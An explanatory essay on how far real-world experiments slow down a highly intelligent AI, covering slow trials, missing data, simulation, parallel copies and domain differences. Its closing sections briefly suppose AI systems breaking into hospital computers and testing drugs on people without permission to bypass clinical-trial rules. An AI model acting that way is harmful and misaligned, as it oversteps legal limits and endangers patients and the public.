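The best example in the paper is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton think access to the world is what today's systems lack, which is nearly the opposite of the idea that intelligence can do without it.

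### How much does the world slow it down?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, calls the belief that thinking alone can solve problems "thinkism". His Technium essay *Thinkism* responds to a scenario in which an AI solves protein folding within hours, orders proteins by email, and two days later has a device that builds more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly thinks this confuses intelligence with work. Researchers need many experiments to find out how cells age, and cells have a slow metabolism that thinking can't speed up. He argues that an intelligence can have thoughts without experiments and prototypes, but can't get results.

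One part of that scenario has largely come true, in a way that supports both sides. DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shape of many proteins in minutes or hours each, while laboratories used to need months or years. But it learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century. It has made many further experiments to determine protein shapes unnecessary, though biologists still have to test what a new protein does in a cell.

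In his essay, Amodei reframes the question in terms of returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. He lists five things that could hold back a very intelligent system.

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals and hardware take time to respond, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
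- Some systems are inherently complex or chaotic.
- People impose constraints, including laws, clinical trial rules and their own reluctance to change their habits.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Genewein and colleagues list similar limits and add that manipulating matter takes time, energy and materials, even with a perfect design. They also warn that one can rarely tell from such limits whether a particular achievement, such as curing ageing, is possible.

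These limits apply to different claims. Slow experiments are a reason to doubt that an agent could learn quickly, but not that it could learn eventually. Missing data is a reason to doubt that it could work things out without further contact with the world. Chaos can prevent an agent from making accurate predictions even if it has plenty of time and good instruments.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI at Princeton, argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, and should, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan separates methods from applications and adoption, and expects even transformative effects to unfold slowly. This argument is mainly about how soon knowledge changes anything. If an AI discovered a drug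 tomorrow, patients would still have to wait for a company to make it and doctors to prescribe it.

### Ten trials in a row

A simple calculation shows how much faster thinking can help. Assume that a research programme needs ten successive trials of one year each, and that human researchers need six months after each trial to analyse the results and plan what to do next. If there are $n$ trials, each lasting $t$ years, with $g$ years of human thinking after each, then an agent that thinks $s$ times as fast finishes after

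$$T = n\left(t + \frac{g}{s}\right)$$

years. The table applies the formula with these made-up figures. The last two rows also assume that the agent thinks 1,000 times as fast as people.

| Arrangement | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| Human researchers | 15 years |
| Thinking 10 times as fast | 10.5 years |
| Thinking 1,000 times as fast | 10 years and 2 days |
| Six trials instead of ten | 6 years |
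| Six trials that each take three months | 1.5 years |

Faster thinking alone cannot bring the total below ten years, so it speeds up the programme by at most a factor of 1.5. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence should outperform tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. It could do that on a programme like this one only by changing the trials.

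### Fewer trials, or shorter ones

A more intelligent agent might need fewer trials because it chooses them better. An experiment with two equally likely results provides one bit of information, but if the agent is already 99% sure of the result, it provides only about 0.08 bits on average. The agent could therefore learn as much from one well-chosen trial as from about twelve predictable ones. But ten yes/no results can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, and the agent needs reasonable probabilities to recognise which experiments are informative. Choosing better trials also doesn't make each one faster.

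Better instruments can provide more information per trial and sometimes give an answer sooner. Amodei estimates that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a technique for measuring or altering living things. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His evidence is that the same few people often make them, and that some were possible long before anyone made them. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but nobody turned it into a gene-editing tool for another 25 years.

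The CRISPR delay is good evidence that a smarter reader of the existing literature could have saved time. The repeated successes are weaker evidence, because successful scientists also tend to get better laboratories and more funding.

Simulation can replace a trial altogether if the agent knows the relevant laws and has enough computing power. It also lets the agent make mistakes safely. But Genewein and colleagues doubt that anyone can simulate new organisms, economies or the weather precisely enough over long periods. Kelly adds that researchers have to check a simulation against the real system, and they can't do that faster than the real system runs. If nobody knows that a drug interferes with a certain liver enzyme, a simulated liver won't include the effect.

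Digital agents can also work as many copies and share what they learn. Ten thousand robots that each practise for an hour collect more than a year's worth of experience. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep computer chips improving at their historical rate. An organisation with enough hardware could run 18 times as many artificial researchers within hours or weeks. Copying removes a shortage of researchers, and it helps wherever many short experiments can run side by side.

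Copies can even shorten a chain of successive trials. Suppose that each of the ten trials has two possible results and that each result calls for a different next trial. The agent could start every trial it might need at once: one for the first stage, two for the second, four for the third and so on, for a total of 1,023. The programme would then take one year. With four possible results per trial, it would need about 350,000 trials. The agent would also have to specify every trial in advance, without using tools or materials from earlier ones. Copying the agent costs little, but each extra trial needs its own laboratory and patients.

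Genewein and colleagues mention in passing another weakness of sharing, which is that watching what others did isn't always enough to learn what to do. For example, if doctors gave a helpful treatment mainly to their sickest patients, records of who died could make it look harmful. An agent with only those records might not be able to correct for this unless it knew why the doctors chose those patients.

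Amodei expects intelligent systems to find ways around more of these obstacles over time, such as by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells or by building a better particle accelerator. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, asks how anyone could be confident that most of his bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes that trials must always take as long as they do today. But it isn't evidence that a shortcut exists for any particular trial, and an agent may have to run slow experiments to find one.

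### What can it work out without looking?

In mathematics, an agent may need very little further contact with the world. A proof checker is a program, so an agent such as AlphaProof can practise and get reliable feedback without observing anything outside the computer. Genewein and colleagues list several recent results from AI systems, including a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that software can check. These systems started with a great deal of human mathematics, so their results are evidence that an agent can succeed without new observations, but not without prior knowledge.

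An agent could start learning about the physical world from the enormous written record. Language models can already process several books within seconds. Such reading can lead to new ideas. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers described changes in the blood of people with Raynaud's disease, which restricts circulation in the fingers, while another group reported that fish oil had the opposite effects. Hardly anyone had connected the two. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial in 1989 found that it helped some patients.

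Kelly goes too far, then, when he claims that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. They might find something in old data that everyone else has missed. But they couldn't extract a measurement that nobody has made, and Swanson's idea still needed a trial. Even an agent that relies on reading has second-hand access to the world, because the written record consists largely of other people's observations.

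Silver and Sutton worry that second-hand access also passes on mistakes. In their example, an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond both ways of thinking by testing them. Without such tests, Silver and Sutton argue, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Their argument is persuasive for false beliefs that are consistent with everything written down, but less so for beliefs that contradict each other, because an agent can find contradictions by thinking, as Einstein did with Newton's and Maxwell's theories.

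Genewein and colleagues discuss a stronger version, which one of them, Alexander Lerchner, calls the abstraction barrier. According to this hypothesis, computation alone can't discover basic new concepts, because an agent with its own experiences must connect symbols to physical reality. A system trained on human concepts might then recombine them very quickly without adding new ones. This seems doubtful as a general claim, since AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go, and GPT-6 Astra invented its own shorthand for unfamiliar games. But both did so in closed games, where the computer could immediately show the results of an action. Testing new concepts about chemistry or living things takes longer, even if a machine thinks of them in seconds.

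### Ignorant in one domain, capable in another

An agent can be useful or dangerous without knowing everything. In software, an experiment can take seconds. A programmer who runs ten successive ten-second tests and thinks for half an hour after each one needs about five hours. An agent that thinks 1,000 times as fast finishes the same work in about two minutes. It is therefore about 150 times as fast overall, compared with 1.5 times in the programme of one-year trials.

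Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and that found nearly a thousand weaknesses in Linux that could give a user extra privileges. Neither task requires knowing how cells age. A system that would need decades of experiments to cure a disease could therefore already be able to break into a hospital's computers.

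How much slow experiments limit progress also varies by domain. Silver and Sutton think the time that real-world trials take could make AI safer, since it might limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. This limit applies to building better chips, which requires factories, but much less to improving software. Genewein and colleagues note that even digital researchers have to wait for their experiments, though simulated experiments are usually faster than physical ones.

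Human constraints are even less dependable for slowing down an agent. Amodei assumes that a well-designed AI would respect the law and avoid harming people, and treats an AI that doesn't as a separate problem. An agent willing to test a drug on people without permission would avoid the delay that clinical trial rules impose on one that wants to sell an approved drug.

Missing knowledge can also make a capable agent more dangerous. An agent that is very good at saving electricity might cut power to a building because it doesn't know that someone inside depends on a ventilator. That one fact would be enough to avoid the mistake, but if it isn't in the agent's records, the agent has to ask or look before it acts.
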